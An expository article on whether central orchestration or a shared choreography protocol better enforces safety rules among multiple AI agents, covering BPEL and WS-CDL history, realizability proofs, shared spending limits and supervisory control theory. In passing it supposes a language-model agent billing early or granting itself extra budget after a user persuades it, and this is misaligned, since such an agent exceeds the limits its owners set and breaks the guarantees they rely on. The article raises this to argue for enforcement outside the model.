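# Orchestration and choreography in multi-agent AI: does central control or a shared protocol better guarantee safe joint behaviour?

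## Orchestration, choreography and what counts as a safety guarantee

Orchestration and choreography are two ways to coordinate separate programs that work together by sending messages. In orchestration, one running component decides which participant acts next. In choreography, the participants share a description of the legal message exchanges covering all of them, and each follows its own part, with no component in charge at run time. Engineers drew the contrast in the early 2000s for web services, the programs that companies offer to one another over the internet. Anyone who deploys several AI agents together now faces the same choice. An agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses its own actions and exchanges messages with others. Agents can spend money, delete files and make commitments on someone's behalf, so the choice of design is partly about safety.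 Which design gives better grounds for believing that the agents together will do no harm?

A small example is a travel booking from the *Web Service Choreography Interface* (2002), a proposal by four software companies that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published for discussion. One agent acts for a traveller, one for a travel agency and one for an airline. The traveller's agent orders a trip, receives a proposed itinerary, and then confirms or cancels. If it confirms, the agency's agent books seats with the airline's agent and bills the traveller.

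The agency could orchestrate this with a workflow program that calls each agent in turn, requesting the order from the traveller's agent, seats from the airline's agent, a confirmation from the traveller's agent, and so on through to the bill. This program is the orchestrator, and here it is fixed code. An orchestrator that is a language-model agent is called a lead agent, and it chooses each step as it goes instead of following a script.

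To choreograph the booking, the three owners would agree on a document that fixes the order of messages: itinerary after order, seats after confirmation, bill after seats. Each participant's part in it is a role. Each owner then writes a program for its own role or derives one mechanically from the shared document, a step engineers call projection. Realizability is the problem of whether separate programs, each seeing only its own messages, can reproduce the agreed behaviour exactly. An agent conforms to its role when the messages it sends stay within what the role allows. An agency's agent that bills before the confirmation does not conform, but one that books the most expensive seats on the plane does, because the document fixes only the order of messages.

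### How the two words came apart

In August 2002 the members of a W3C mailing list argued about whether the two words differed in meaning. Edwin Khodabakchian, of the software firm Collaxa, thought they named two problems: documenting the messages that several services exchange, and writing logic that calls several services in the right order. Sanjiva Weerawarana of IBM was not so sure. The business-process language BPEL4WS had earlier been called WS-Orchestration and then WS-Choreography, and he attributed the changes to marketing and politics. Chapman (2002), then at Oracle, replied that dancers have learned their steps from a choreographer who does not control the live performance, whereas an orchestra has a conductor in the room. By this account the difference is control at run time. That sense has lasted, though it took time to settle. A W3C proposal from about the same period still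 used "choreography" for the whole field, including orchestration.

A year later, *Web Services Orchestration and Choreography* (2003), by Chris Peltz of Hewlett-Packard, made the contrast popular. It defined orchestration as control from one party's perspective and choreography as the tracking of message sequences among several parties. Peltz also classified the languages of the day under these two terms, but his classification of BPEL, the Business Process Execution Language, needs correcting. BPEL has executable processes, which an engine can run, and abstract processes, which leave out internal details and serve only as descriptions. Peltz equated the executable kind with orchestration and the abstract kind with choreography.

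But an abstract process still describes only one participant's side. OASIS's *Web Services Business Process Execution Language Version 2.0* (2007), the final standard from the industry body that took over the language, limits BPEL to the message exchanges of "a specific role in the interaction". Suppose the airline's agent sends the ticket straight to the traveller's agent. A choreography of the booking would include that message, but the agency's BPEL process, whether abstract or executable, would not, because the agency neither sends nor receives it. Weerawarana had conceded in the 2002 exchange that BPEL4WS did not yet handle global models.

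Global descriptions had their own languages. In the Web Service Choreography Interface (WSCI), the source of the travel example, each participant publishes an interface that covers its own part, and a separate global model links the interfaces together. W3C's *Web Services Choreography Description Language Version 1.0* (2005), or WS-CDL, starts instead with a single contract that covers everyone's observable behaviour. Nobody executes the contract itself; each company builds its own part in whatever technology it likes and tests the result against the shared text. In W3C's illustration, one company implements its part in BPEL and its partner uses Java or C#, so an orchestration can run inside a choreography. The lack of a central point also limits the language. A draft primer, W3C's *Web Services Choreography Description Language: Primer*, explains that WS-CDL has no global variables because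 the place where they were stored would become a centre.

The case for choreography in these documents rests mainly on ownership. W3C observed that companies are often unwilling to hand control of their processes to their partners. The WSCI proposal added that on the open web a company may pick its partners while a process is under way, which a central engine is poorly suited to handle. Christopher Ferris, another IBM engineer in the 2002 exchange, passed on a stronger view from former colleagues, that a process spanning several domains of trust cannot, or should not, have a central controller. These are good reasons why a central controller may be unavailable, but they are not evidence that peers under shared rules behave more safely than participants under a central controller.

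BPEL became a full OASIS standard in April 2007, but WS-CDL never became a finished standard. According to W3C's *Web Services Choreography Working Group* page, WS-CDL was still a Candidate Recommendation, two stages short, when the group closed on 10 July 2009.

### What a guarantee consists of

Correct behaviour can mean safety or liveness, and guaranteeing each requires different methods. A safety property is a statement that some bad event never happens, such as "the traveller never pays before confirming". A liveness property is a statement that some good event eventually happens, such as "every order gets an answer".

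The difference shows up in the record of a run, which lists messages and actions in the order they occurred. If a run violates a safety property, the violation is complete at a definite point in the record, and nothing afterwards can undo it. No finite record can prove that a liveness property has failed, because an order that has waited a week may still get its answer tomorrow. A component that every payment passes through can therefore enforce a safety property by refusing the payment that would complete a violation, but it cannot make an airline reply. For this reason, designers tend to replace "eventually" with a deadline. "Every order gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property because it has a definite moment of failure, and a timer can enforce it by sending the traveller a refusal when the 24 hours are nearly up.

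Deadlock is a state in which participants wait for one another and none can proceed. Suppose the agreed rules do not settle whether the ticket or the payment comes first. The airline's agent won't send the ticket until it receives the payment, and the agency's agent won't pay until it receives the ticket. Both conform to their roles, but the booking never completes. "The agents never reach a deadlock" is formally a safety property, since a deadlock is an identifiable bad state, but the traveller loses liveness. No one has paid wrongly, but a switched-off booking system also satisfies every rule about payments, so a proof of safety alone does little to show that a system is useful.

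A safety guarantee has three parts: a property, the assumptions under which it holds, and an enforcement point, the place where something stops the forbidden action. Take the rule that the traveller never pays before confirming, and suppose that the card processor refuses any charge that lacks a confirmation digitally signed by the traveller's agent. The processor is the enforcement point. The assumptions are that every charge goes through this processor, that nobody else can produce the signature, and that the processor's check has no bugs. If the agency also keeps the card number on file and can charge it through another processor, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the rule and the check have not changed. The signature also proves only that the traveller's agent confirmed. Whether the traveller wanted the trip depends on a further assumption about that agent.

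If the rule appears only in a lead agent's instructions, the enforcement point is the language model, and the guarantee assumes that the model follows the instruction every time, whatever the other agents write to it. Tests can show that this is likely, but they cannot show that the model will never break the rule. With fixed code, an engineer can at least examine every path through the program, and some checks happen before anything runs. For example, OASIS requires BPEL software to reject a process definition that fails any of a set list of checks.

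The same three parts can be used to assess other guarantees. W3C's WS-CDL specification called interoperability "guaranteed" as long as the observable message sequences stay the same, however much each company changes its internal logic. The property is that the partners' messages remain compatible, and the main assumption is that every partner conforms. Where partners must agree on an outcome even though messages may get lost, the specification also requires a separate coordination protocol. The guarantee has no enforcement point. W3C intended conformance to be easy to determine, which helps in a dispute but doesn't stop an agency from breaking the contract by billing too early.

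### Three questions inside two words

"Orchestration" and "choreography" each combine answers to three questions: who decides the next step, where the rules are kept, and where they are enforced. In the textbook versions, an orchestrator decides the next step, holds the rules and enforces them, while peers decide for themselves, share the rules and each enforce them on their own actions. Real systems mix these answers. The table below shows four ways to set up the booking, all with the rule that no payment may be made before confirmation. An adapter, in the third row, is a small program between an agent and the network that checks messages as they pass.

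| Set-up | Who decides the next step | Where the rule stands | What stops an early payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's workflow program calls all three agents | The program | The program's code | The program, which reaches the payment step only after a confirmation |
| A lead agent directs the others, and a card processor checks confirmations | The lead agent | The lead agent's instructions and the processor's policy | The card processor |
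| Three owners share a protocol, and each runs an adapter | Each agent, within its role | The protocol | The traveller's adapter, which rejects an early bill |
| Three owners share a protocol and use one card processor | Each agent, within its role | The protocol and the processor's policy | The card processor |

Orchestration here means a lead agent with a card processor, and choreography means three owners with a protocol and a card processor. Both designs protect equally well against early payment, because the same check stops the same charge on the same assumptions, whoever decided to attempt it. The designs differ on harms that the processor cannot detect, such as a booking for the wrong week.

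The workflow program looks like the strictest of the four arrangements, but its order of steps binds only the actions that go through it. If the airline's agent can charge a card without waiting for a call from the program, the sequence can't prevent a charge at the wrong time. To assess a claim that central control is safer, we therefore need to know what is controlled and over which channel. A system can centralise its decisions without restricting payments, or let every agent decide for itself and still send all the money through one gate.

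### Deployed systems in 2026

A typical design within a single company has a lead agent that delegates to specialists. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) describes a pattern drawn from several customers' systems. The lead agent first decides whether a request falls within the system's remit, then hands the work to specialists, which query company data, run code in a sandbox and draw on confidential material that may inform an answer but must not be exposed. Keeping that material from being exposed is a safety property, and relying on the lead agent's judgement would be a weak way to enforce it. Microsoft advises making control boundaries explicit and proving that each one holds. The customer remains responsible for authorisation and for evidence that the whole system behaves correctly. In October 2026, some features for enforcing boundaries outside the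 model, including controls on outgoing network traffic and intervention points on the agents' use of tools, were still in preview, and Microsoft did not recommend them for production.

Agents with different owners usually connect through a protocol, and the most prominent general one is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). By August 2026 more than 150 organisations backed it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a task. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) lists the states a task can be in, such as working, waiting for input, completed or rejected. It also lists the errors a client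 gets for invalid requests, such as trying to cancel a completed task or send it another message. The requesting agent sees the card, the task's progress and the results, but has no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans.

A2A is thus a set of rules for one delegation between two agents, not a choreography of a whole transaction. In the travel booking, the traveller's agent would open a task with the agency's agent, which would open another with the airline's. A2A governs the steps within each task but does not make the payment wait for the traveller's confirmation. The agents' owners have to write and enforce that rule elsewhere. They could enforce it in a gateway on the path between the agents, and the Agentic AI Foundation hosts routing and policy software of this kind as a separate project from A2A. A lead agent can also use A2A to delegate work to agents that belong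 to other firms. It then decides which agents to call and when, but does not control how they do the work.

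## One purchase order as a BPEL process and as a choreography

The BPEL specification from OASIS opens with a worked example in which a manufacturer, here the seller, runs a process to handle a customer's purchase order. The process uses three services: an invoicer that calculates the price, a shipper, and a scheduler that plans production. The example is short enough to write out first as a BPEL process and then as a choreography.

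### The seller's process

The process begins with a receive, a step that waits for a message, in this case the customer's purchase order. Its arrival creates a new instance of the process, a running copy with its own data, so the seller can handle many purchases at once. The instance then enters a flow, a block whose branches run in parallel:

- In the shipping branch, the seller sends the shipper a request, gets back a shipping price, and waits for a second message with the shipping date.
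- In the invoicing branch, the seller sends the purchase order to the invoicer, follows it with the shipping price, and waits for the finished invoice.
- In the scheduling branch, the seller sends the purchase order to the scheduler and follows it with the shipping date.

Each call to another service is an invoke. The process also has two links, each of which makes a step in one branch wait for a step in another. One link delays the message with the shipping price until the shipper has provided the price, and the other does the same for the shipping date. Once all three branches have finished, a reply sends the invoice to the customer.

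The shipper may answer the request with a fault, an error message that means it cannot complete the order. The BPEL engine then stops the normal work and runs a fault handler, which passes the fault on to the customer. By then the scheduler may already have the purchase order, since its branch started at the same time as the shipper's, and no step in the example stops it. BPEL lets a designer attach compensation steps that undo finished work, and the engine runs them if something later goes wrong or a partner asks for a reversal. The example has no compensation steps, and adding one for the scheduler would take more than a change to the seller's process, because the scheduler's interface has only two operations, one for the purchase order and one for the shipping date, and neither cancels anything.

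The engine enforces the safety property "the customer never gets the invoice before the seller has sent the scheduler the shipping date" through the sequence of steps, because the reply comes after the flow. An invoice that arrives early has no effect until the process reaches the step that waits for it. But the guarantee depends on invoices reaching the customer only through the seller. The seller's first message to the invoicer includes the customer's details, so the invoicer could bill the customer directly and the engine would not detect it. The engine also cannot detect whether the scheduler really waits for the shipping date before it starts production, or whether the shipper and the scheduler have privately agreed on another date. The process definition describes each partner only by its interface, meaning the operations it offers and the format of its messages.

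BPEL also has timers, but the example sets none, so a silent shipper leaves the purchase open for ever.

### The same purchase as a choreography

A literal translation of a successful purchase would list ten messages, every one of them with the seller as sender or receiver. A choreography can also include messages between the other parties, so the shipper can send the price and the date straight to the services that need them. That leaves seven messages, in this sequence:

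1. Customer → Seller: purchase order
2. Seller → Invoicer: purchase order
3. Seller → Scheduler: purchase order
4. Seller → Shipper: shipping request
5. Shipper → Invoicer: shipping price
6. Shipper → Scheduler: shipping date
7. Invoicer → Customer: invoice

Projection gives each party its own part. The shipper waits for a request, sends a price to the invoicer, and sends a date to the scheduler. The seller is done after message 4, and no party sees all seven messages.

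A refusal by the shipper takes more messages in the choreography than in the BPEL process, where the engine learned of the fault and told the customer. In the choreography, the invoicer and the scheduler are both waiting for the shipper, so the shipper has to tell each of them that it has refused, and the invoicer has to tell the customer. When one party makes a choice, every party whose next step depends on that choice must learn of it.

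W3C's language for such descriptions, WS-CDL, uses the structured text format XML. W3C announced the first public draft on 27 April 2004 in a press release, *World Wide Web Consortium Publishes First Public Working Draft of Web Services*. BEA Systems, Apple and Cisco endorsed it, but InternetNews' *W3C Inks Key Web Services Language* noted that Microsoft and IBM were not among the listed supporters. Those two companies supplied both chairs of the OASIS committee that finished BPEL in 2007. WS-CDL got no further than Candidate Recommendation, which it reached on 9 November 2005, according to W3C.

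### A sequence that no set of peers can keep

Suppose the seller wants the same guarantee as before, that no invoice goes out until the scheduler has been sent the shipping date. In the BPEL process, one program sends both messages, so it can send them in the right order. In the choreography, the shipper sends the date and the invoicer sends the invoice. The invoicer cannot detect whether the shipping date (message 6) has been sent, so it may bill too early.

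In the smallest version of the problem, A must send to B before C sends to D. C takes no part in the first message, so it can't tell whether A has sent it. Any program that lets C send after A therefore also lets C send before A, and no set of separate programs can keep the sequence. Fu, Bultan and Su use this case in *Conversation Protocols* to show that some protocols are unrealizable. In the list of seven, the first six messages are safe because each sender after the first has just sent or received the previous message, but the sender of message 7 has done neither.

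One fix is for the shipper to send the invoicer a "date sent" notice between messages 6 and 7, and for the invoicer to wait for it before billing. The seller could avoid the extra message by swapping 5 and 6, so that the shipping price also serves as the notice, but then the invoicer cannot finish its calculation until the shipper has fixed a date. Both fixes guarantee only that the shipper has sent the date before the invoicer bills. If the seller also needs the scheduler to have received the date, the scheduler has to send the notice.

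Basu and Bultan's *Automated Choreography Repair* describes two methods for making such repairs automatically. One adds synchronising messages, as above. The other relaxes the choreography so that it also permits the sequences the peers would produce anyway. Here, relaxation would make the choreography realizable by allowing the early invoice, which the seller wanted to prevent.

Message queues can also make a sequence unrealizable. *Analysis and Verification of Service Interaction Protocols* (Salaün, 2010) gives a case in which A must send a request before C sends A an update. If sending and receiving happen together, A can refuse the update until it has sent its request. If messages wait in a queue, A cannot stop C from sending the update too early, so the services cannot guarantee the required order. Services on the internet normally communicate in this second, asynchronous way.

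A branch where two parties can act at once can also go wrong, as it did in Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research. Programs in Singularity communicated under written contracts, and according to a design note, two programs verified against the same contract would never deadlock. Basu and Bultan describe an earlier study that disproved this. In a contract for reservations, the client could cancel while the server was still deciding. The client could send "cancel" and wait for "cancelled" when the server had already sent "failed". Under the contract, the server could then treat "cancel" as the end of the conversation, leaving the client waiting for an answer that would never come. The contract itself was at fault, since both programs had followed their roles in it.

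### Can a computer check a choreography?

A person can do the check by hand for seven messages. Protocols with loops are harder to check because queues can grow without limit, giving the system infinitely many possible states. Fu and colleagues found three conditions that together guarantee realizability and that a program can test. In their model, each participant has one queue for incoming messages, and the protocol has a finite number of states.

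The first condition, lossless join, requires the protocol to allow any sequence that looks correct to every participant separately. The small example fails this condition because the protocol forbids "C to D, then A to B", which looks correct to each of the four parties. The second, synchronous compatibility, requires that whenever a participant is ready to send a message, the receiver's role allows the receiver to accept it. The third, autonomy, requires that each participant can decide by itself at every point whether to send, wait or stop.

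If a protocol meets all three conditions, the programs projected from it produce exactly the permitted sequences, so an engineer can prove a property of the protocol and rely on it in the programs. Fu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of finished programs with unlimited queues, whether their messages satisfy a given property, which is a good reason to write the choreography first. The three conditions are stricter than necessary, though, so a protocol that fails one of them may still be realizable.

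Synchronizability seemed to provide an exact test. A system is synchronizable if its programs send the same sequences of messages with queues as they would with handshakes. Basu and Bultan used this property in *Choreography Conformance via Synchronizability* to check whether services follow a choreography. According to a later theorem, restated in their work on repair, a choreography is realizable exactly when its projected programs produce the same sequences as the choreography when each queue holds at most one message. Such a system has finitely many states, so a computer could examine them all.

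Finkel and Lozes (2017) showed in *Synchronizability of Communicating Finite State Machines is not Decidable* that the shortcut is wrong. They built a system of three programs that behaves well with short queues and differently with longer ones. Each pair of programs has its own queue. The first program sends two copies of message *a* to the second, then sends *b* to the third, which responds by sending *c* to the second. The second program can either take both copies of *a* and then *c*, or take *c* first and then send message *d*.

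If each queue holds only one message, the first program cannot send its second *a* until the second program has taken the first. Taking it commits the second program to the first option, so *d* is never sent. If each queue holds two messages, both copies of *a* can sit unread while *b* and *c* are sent, and the second program may then take *c* first and send *d*. A test with one-message queues would not reveal this.

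Finkel and Lozes then proved that no algorithm can decide synchronizability for all systems of three or more programs with a queue for each pair. They found that it can be decided for rings, in which each program sends only to the next. For mailboxes, where all messages to one program share a queue, a different counterexample contradicted a theorem in the 2012 paper on realizability by Basu, Bultan and Meriem Ouederni. The counterexample left open whether some other method could decide the mailbox case. *Synchronisability in Mailbox Communication* (2024) proved a generalised form of that problem undecidable and gave an algorithm for systems connected as a tree.

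These negative results concern arbitrary programs. The problem is easier for a choreography designer, who starts from the global description and projects the programs from it. *Realisability of Control-State Choreographies* (Schewe, Aït-Ameur and Benyagoub, 2020) reports that realizability is decidable in this setting if the choreography has finitely many states. Two conditions, one on successive messages and one on choices, are each necessary and together sufficient for realizability. The paper also extends these conditions to choreographies in which participants send several messages in parallel.

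Work on multiparty session types, which describe protocols in a form that a compiler can check, uses a looser definition of a correct implementation. Under it, the order of two messages between unrelated pairs of participants, as in "A to B, then C to D", usually doesn't matter, because no participant could notice a difference. This definition suits someone who wants to rule out deadlocks and unexpected messages, but not the seller, whose rule about invoices concerns such a pair of messages.

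Even with the looser definition, whether implementability is decidable depends on how a protocol handles choices. *Asynchronous Multiparty Session Type Implementability is Decidable* (2023) proved it decidable for session types in which a single sender makes each choice. Li and Wies (2026), in *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures*, found that for finite protocols with this restriction, the problem is co-NP-complete on all five kinds of network they studied. A flaw therefore always has a short demonstration that a computer can check quickly, but finding it may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the protocol. The problem is undecidable without the single-sender restriction, and *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* (2024) showed that it is also undecidable for a general class of protocols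 with unlimited states and data. An engineer can still check a purchase order with a few branches.

Whether a protocol works also depends on how the network queues messages. Li and Wies describe a scheduler that can give a whole task to one worker or half to each of two, after which the first worker may pass some of its work to the second. When the second worker receives "half" from the first, it can't tell whether another half is coming from the scheduler. If it waits, it may wait forever, and if it replies at once, it may break the agreed sequence. If each pair of participants has its own queue, the first worker can solve the problem by sending "delegate" instead when it passes on half of a whole task. If all messages to the second worker share one queue, the first worker's message can still arrive before the scheduler's. In that case, the scheduler also needs to send the first worker "done"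 after sending the second worker its half.

### Fixed code and agreed meanings

Both designs assume that each service runs fixed code. Projection produces a program for the invoicer, and the proof of realizability holds as long as the invoicer runs that program. A BPEL engine runs the same definition for every purchase, and the seller can test a partner's software and expect it to behave the same way later. A language-model agent acting as the invoicer might wait for the "date sent" notice a thousand times and then bill early because a customer asked for a quick invoice. An adapter could hold that invoice back, but the guarantee would then depend on the adapter.

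The other shared assumption is that each type of message has one agreed meaning. An interface can specify that a shipping price is a number in a certain field, but a company can't tell from the format alone what the number stands for. OASIS gives the similar example of sequence numbers, which may be integers but can't be identified as sequence numbers from that type alone. BPEL therefore lets designers give such data a named property, which helps only if both companies understand the name the same way.

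Suppose the shipper quotes a price without tax and the invoicer takes it to include tax. The customer gets a wrong invoice even though every message arrives in the permitted order. Neither a realizability check nor the BPEL engine would detect this misunderstanding, because it doesn't affect the order of messages. A realizability check can find the ambiguity in the scheduler's "half" because that ambiguity affects which message should come next.

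## Which rules need a central controller, shown by two agents sharing a spending limit

In the purchase order example, one extra message was enough to delay the invoice until the shipper had sent the date. A limit on total spending is harder to keep, because every purchase by one agent changes how much the other may spend. Suppose a company has two purchasing agents, A and B, which together may spend at most 100 a day. On the same day, A needs to buy something for 60 and B something for 50. Either purchase alone is within the limit, but together they total 110.

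A central ledger can enforce the limit with a small program that holds the company's payment credentials and a running total. It takes one request at a time and pays only if the new total would be 100 or less. If A's request for 60 arrives first, the ledger pays it. B's request for 50 would then raise the total to 110, so the ledger rejects it. The total starts at 0 and no step can take it past 100, so the limit holds whatever the agents request and in whatever order.

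The guarantee depends on the ledger handling requests one at a time. If two copies of the ledger each read a total of 0 before the other has recorded a payment, both will pay. As Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, the records may even look correct afterwards. If two copies each show one unit left, both can spend it and write down zero. The merged balance is then zero, which is valid, although two units were spent.

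### Local rules without messages

Now suppose there is no ledger, each agent has its own payment card, and no information passes between them. Each agent follows a local rule, which decides on each purchase using only that agent's own requests and past purchases. To do as well as the ledger, the two local rules would have to approve every purchase that fits within the limit and never let the total exceed 100.

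No pair of local rules can do this. Suppose that on Monday only A has something to buy, for 60. The ledger would approve it, so A's rule must too. On Tuesday only B has something to buy, for 50, and B's rule must approve it for the same reason. On Wednesday both have these purchases to make. A has the same information as on Monday and B has the same information as on Tuesday, so both buy, spending 110 in total. Any pair of local rules therefore either breaks the limit on Wednesday or refuses a harmless purchase on Monday or Tuesday.

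The argument also shows that every safe pair of local rules amounts to a fixed division of the money. Let *a* be the most that A can spend in a day under its rule, and *b* the same for B. Neither agent's spending depends on the other's, so on some day A may spend *a* while B spends *b*. Their spending is therefore guaranteed to stay within the limit only if *a* + *b* ≤ 100. For instance, if each agent may spend 60 based only on its own information, they can spend 120 together. Random choices don't help, because if each agent independently approves its purchase some of the time, both will sometimes approve on the same day.

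Fixed quotas of 50 each are safe, but they block A's purchase on Monday even though B is buying nothing. A 60/40 split would allow that purchase but block B's on Tuesday. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves the same limitation for teams of agents, using a budget of 10 and two purchases of 6. It recommends naming an owner for every constraint that spans several agents. Showing every agent the running total is not enough, because two agents can read it before either spends.

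Database researchers have worked out which other rules have this problem. Suppose two sites start from the same data, which satisfies a rule, and make changes separately, each keeping its own copy within the rule. If merging the copies always gives data that satisfies the rule, the changes are invariant-confluent with respect to it. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) proves that sites can keep a rule without waiting for one another, while staying available and ending up with the same data, if and only if their changes meet this condition. The table applies the paper's results to purchasing agents.

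| Rule | What the agents do | Can they keep the rule without coordinating? |
|---|---|---|
| No order goes to a banned supplier | Place orders | Yes, because each order passes or fails by itself |
| Total spending is at most 100 | Make purchases | No |
| Total spending is at most 100 | Obtain refunds | Yes, because a refund only lowers the total |
| No two orders have the same number | Take numbers from separate ranges | Yes |
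| No two orders have the same number | Choose any number they like | No, because both may choose the same one |
| At least one approved supplier remains | Remove suppliers from the list | No, because each may remove a different one of the last two |

Whether a rule needs a central controller depends on the agents' operations as well as the rule. Coordination here means one party has to wait for another, which could be a central ledger or the other agent, so a rule that needs coordination doesn't necessarily need a central controller.

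### Moving quota by message

A and B can do better than fixed quotas if they can transfer quota to each other. Each starts the day with 50 and follows three steps:

1. To buy something for *x*, check that *x* is no more than your quota, subtract *x* from the quota, and then pay.
2. To transfer an amount *y*, check that *y* is positive and no more than your quota, subtract it, and then send a numbered message worth *y*.
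3. When a transfer arrives, add *y* to your quota, unless a message with the same number has arrived before.

When A needs 60, it asks B for 10. B's quota drops to 40, A's rises to 60, and A makes its purchase. If B then needs 50, it cannot buy, because it has only 40 and A has nothing left to transfer. The ledger gives the same result.

To prove that the limit holds, let *q*_A and *q*_B be the two quotas, *t* the quota in messages that have not yet arrived, and *s* the money spent. At every moment,

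*q*_A + *q*_B + *t* + *s* = 100.

At the start of the day, each agent's quota is 50, and the amount spent, *s*, and the amount in transit, *t*, are both 0. A purchase moves *x* from a quota to *s*. Sending a transfer moves *y* from a quota to *t*, and its arrival moves *y* from *t* to the other quota. A repeated message changes nothing. Every step leaves the sum of the two quotas, *s* and *t* at 100, and no step makes a quota or *t* negative, so *s* can never exceed 100. Delays don't affect the proof. If a transfer is lost, its amount stays in *t* and nobody can spend it, but the limit still holds.

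Databases use the same method. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes the Bounded Counter, in which each copy of the data holds rights to reduce a shared number. A copy's rights are those it created or received, minus those it gave away or used.

The three steps guarantee safety, but they don't guarantee that a purchase goes through. Suppose A and B both need 60 at once and each asks the other for 10. If both agree, each still has 50, and they may repeat the exchange forever. If both refuse, neither can buy, although the ledger would have approved one of the purchases. A tie-break such as "A goes first" helps only while A keeps responding.

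This difficulty has a deeper cause. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) showed that an account from which *k* processes can withdraw allows *k* processes, and no more, to reach agreement. For example, if an account holds 4 and process 1 tries to withdraw 3 while process 2 tries to withdraw 2, only one withdrawal can succeed, and the remaining balance, 1 or 2, is the winner's number. A perfect shared limit would therefore also let the two processes agree on a winner. No deterministic method can guarantee such agreement on a network with unbounded delays if even one participant may crash. An account with a single owner avoids the problem because the owner alone decides the order of its payments. Quotas replace one shared account with two single-owner accounts, so the agents need to agree only when one wants more than its share.

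A late payment confirmation can also cause overspending. Suppose A pays 50 and gets no answer. After a minute, its software treats the payment as failed and restores the 50 to its quota. A then spends the 50 on something else, and the original payment goes through. With B's 50, the total is 150. A longer wait would not solve this, because A cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the money stays reserved until the payment gateway proves that the payment did not happen and no longer can. They checked the protocol with formal models and simulated crashes, but not in a production system. A central ledger that pays through an outside bank needs the same precaution.

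### When an agent invents quota

The proof assumes that both agents follow the steps. If A adds 20 to its quota without receiving a transfer, the quotas add up to 120, and total spending can reach 120 too. B cannot detect this, because every message it receives is valid. A language-model agent might do this because it made an arithmetic mistake, or because a user persuaded it that someone had approved a bigger budget.

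An ordinary bug can have the same effect. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that divides a budget when one agent hands work to another. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with 100 could give a child −20 and keep 120. The two quotas still added up to 100. The proof must therefore assume that no quota is negative, as well as that the quotas have the correct sum. Version 0.0.4 fixed the bug.

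*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 budget overruns by language-model agents, proposes a stricter safeguard. It represents a budget as an object in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that uses a budget after giving it away. This stops a checked program from accidentally copying a budget, but doesn't cover another company's agent.

The central ledger still enforces the spending limit if A records quota it was never given, because the ledger holds the payment credentials and uses its own total to decide whether to pay. As with the card processor in the travel booking, this assumes that the agents have no other way to pay.

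Peers can also stop an agent from cheating without a central ledger. In Guerraoui and colleagues' protocol, each participant signs its transfers and broadcasts them to everyone. The others accept a transfer only if it is the next in the sender's sequence and the sender's recorded balance covers it. A's invented 20 is not in its recorded balance, so a seller who follows the protocol rejects the payment. The broadcast delivers each sender's messages to everyone in the same order, so A cannot show different histories to different sellers. In a trial with up to 100 processes, this design handled 1.5 to 6 times as many transfers as one that put all transfers in a single agreed order.

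Here the recipients do the enforcing, and the guarantee depends on them checking each payment and on enough participants behaving correctly for the broadcast to work. Keeping the accounts separate also helps. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) allows shared accounts but assumes that co-owners trust one another. If one owner is corrupted, the others lose their guarantees too.

### What a controller must be able to stop and see

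Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham began and set out in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), gives general conditions for enforcing rules about sequences of events. The set of event sequences that a system can produce is called *L*. A supervisor watches the events and, after each one, can block some of the events that might come next. The events it can block, such as payments through the ledger, are called controllable, and the rest, such as payments with a card that A keeps, are called uncontrollable.

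Let *K* be the set of sequences that obey the rule at every step, and *U* the set of uncontrollable events. *K* is controllable if

*KU* ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*,

where *KU* contains every sequence in *K* followed by one event from *U*. In other words, as long as the rule has held so far, no event that the supervisor is unable to block can break it. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can permit exactly the sequences in *K* if and only if this condition holds.

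The shared limit meets the condition when every payment goes through the ledger, but not if A also has its own card with a limit of 60. After B has spent 50, A can spend 60 and no supervisor can prevent it. The theory also identifies the largest part of *K* that a supervisor can enforce, which here requires the ledger to cap B's spending at 40. If A's card has no limit, no central controller can enforce any part of *K*, however well it is designed.

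The theory assumes that the supervisor sees every event before the next decision and that *L* includes everything the system can do. Ramadge and Wonham warn that a single best solution may no longer exist when communication takes time or events happen simultaneously. The second assumption is especially hard to meet for language-model agents, because nobody can list every way an agent with a web browser might spend money.

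Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, extended the theory to several local supervisors that enforce one global rule. Each supervisor sees only some events and can block only some. They can enforce the rule exactly only if it is co-observable as well as controllable. Rudie and Willems (1993) give the full definition of co-observability in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*. For a rule that must hold at every step, whenever a controllable event *e* would break the rule after a permitted history, at least one supervisor that can block *e* must have enough information to do so. That supervisor has enough information if *e* is also forbidden after every other permitted history that looks the same to it.

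Let *s* be "B spends 50" and *e* be "A spends 60". Only A's supervisor can block *e*, but it cannot distinguish *s* from a day without purchases, when *e* would be allowed. The spending limit is therefore not co-observable. The argument about Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday depends on the same missing information.

*Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) explains that supervisors can restore co-observability by telling one another about events. This works for the spending limit if A learns of each purchase by B before making its own next decision. If A pays 60 before it receives notice of B's 50, together they exceed the limit. A late quota transfer can't cause this, because the receiver has less to spend until the transfer arrives.

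For systems with finitely many states, Rudie and Willems found a test for co-observability that runs in time polynomial in the number of states. No polynomial-time method can build the local supervisors, even when they exist. If a rule fails the test, a designer might settle for supervisors that keep the rule by permitting less than it allows, as fixed quotas do. Finding such supervisors is easy for the spending limit, but a lecture handout by Schmidt cites a 2004 proof by Tripakis that the problem is undecidable in general.

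### Can a computer design the local programs?

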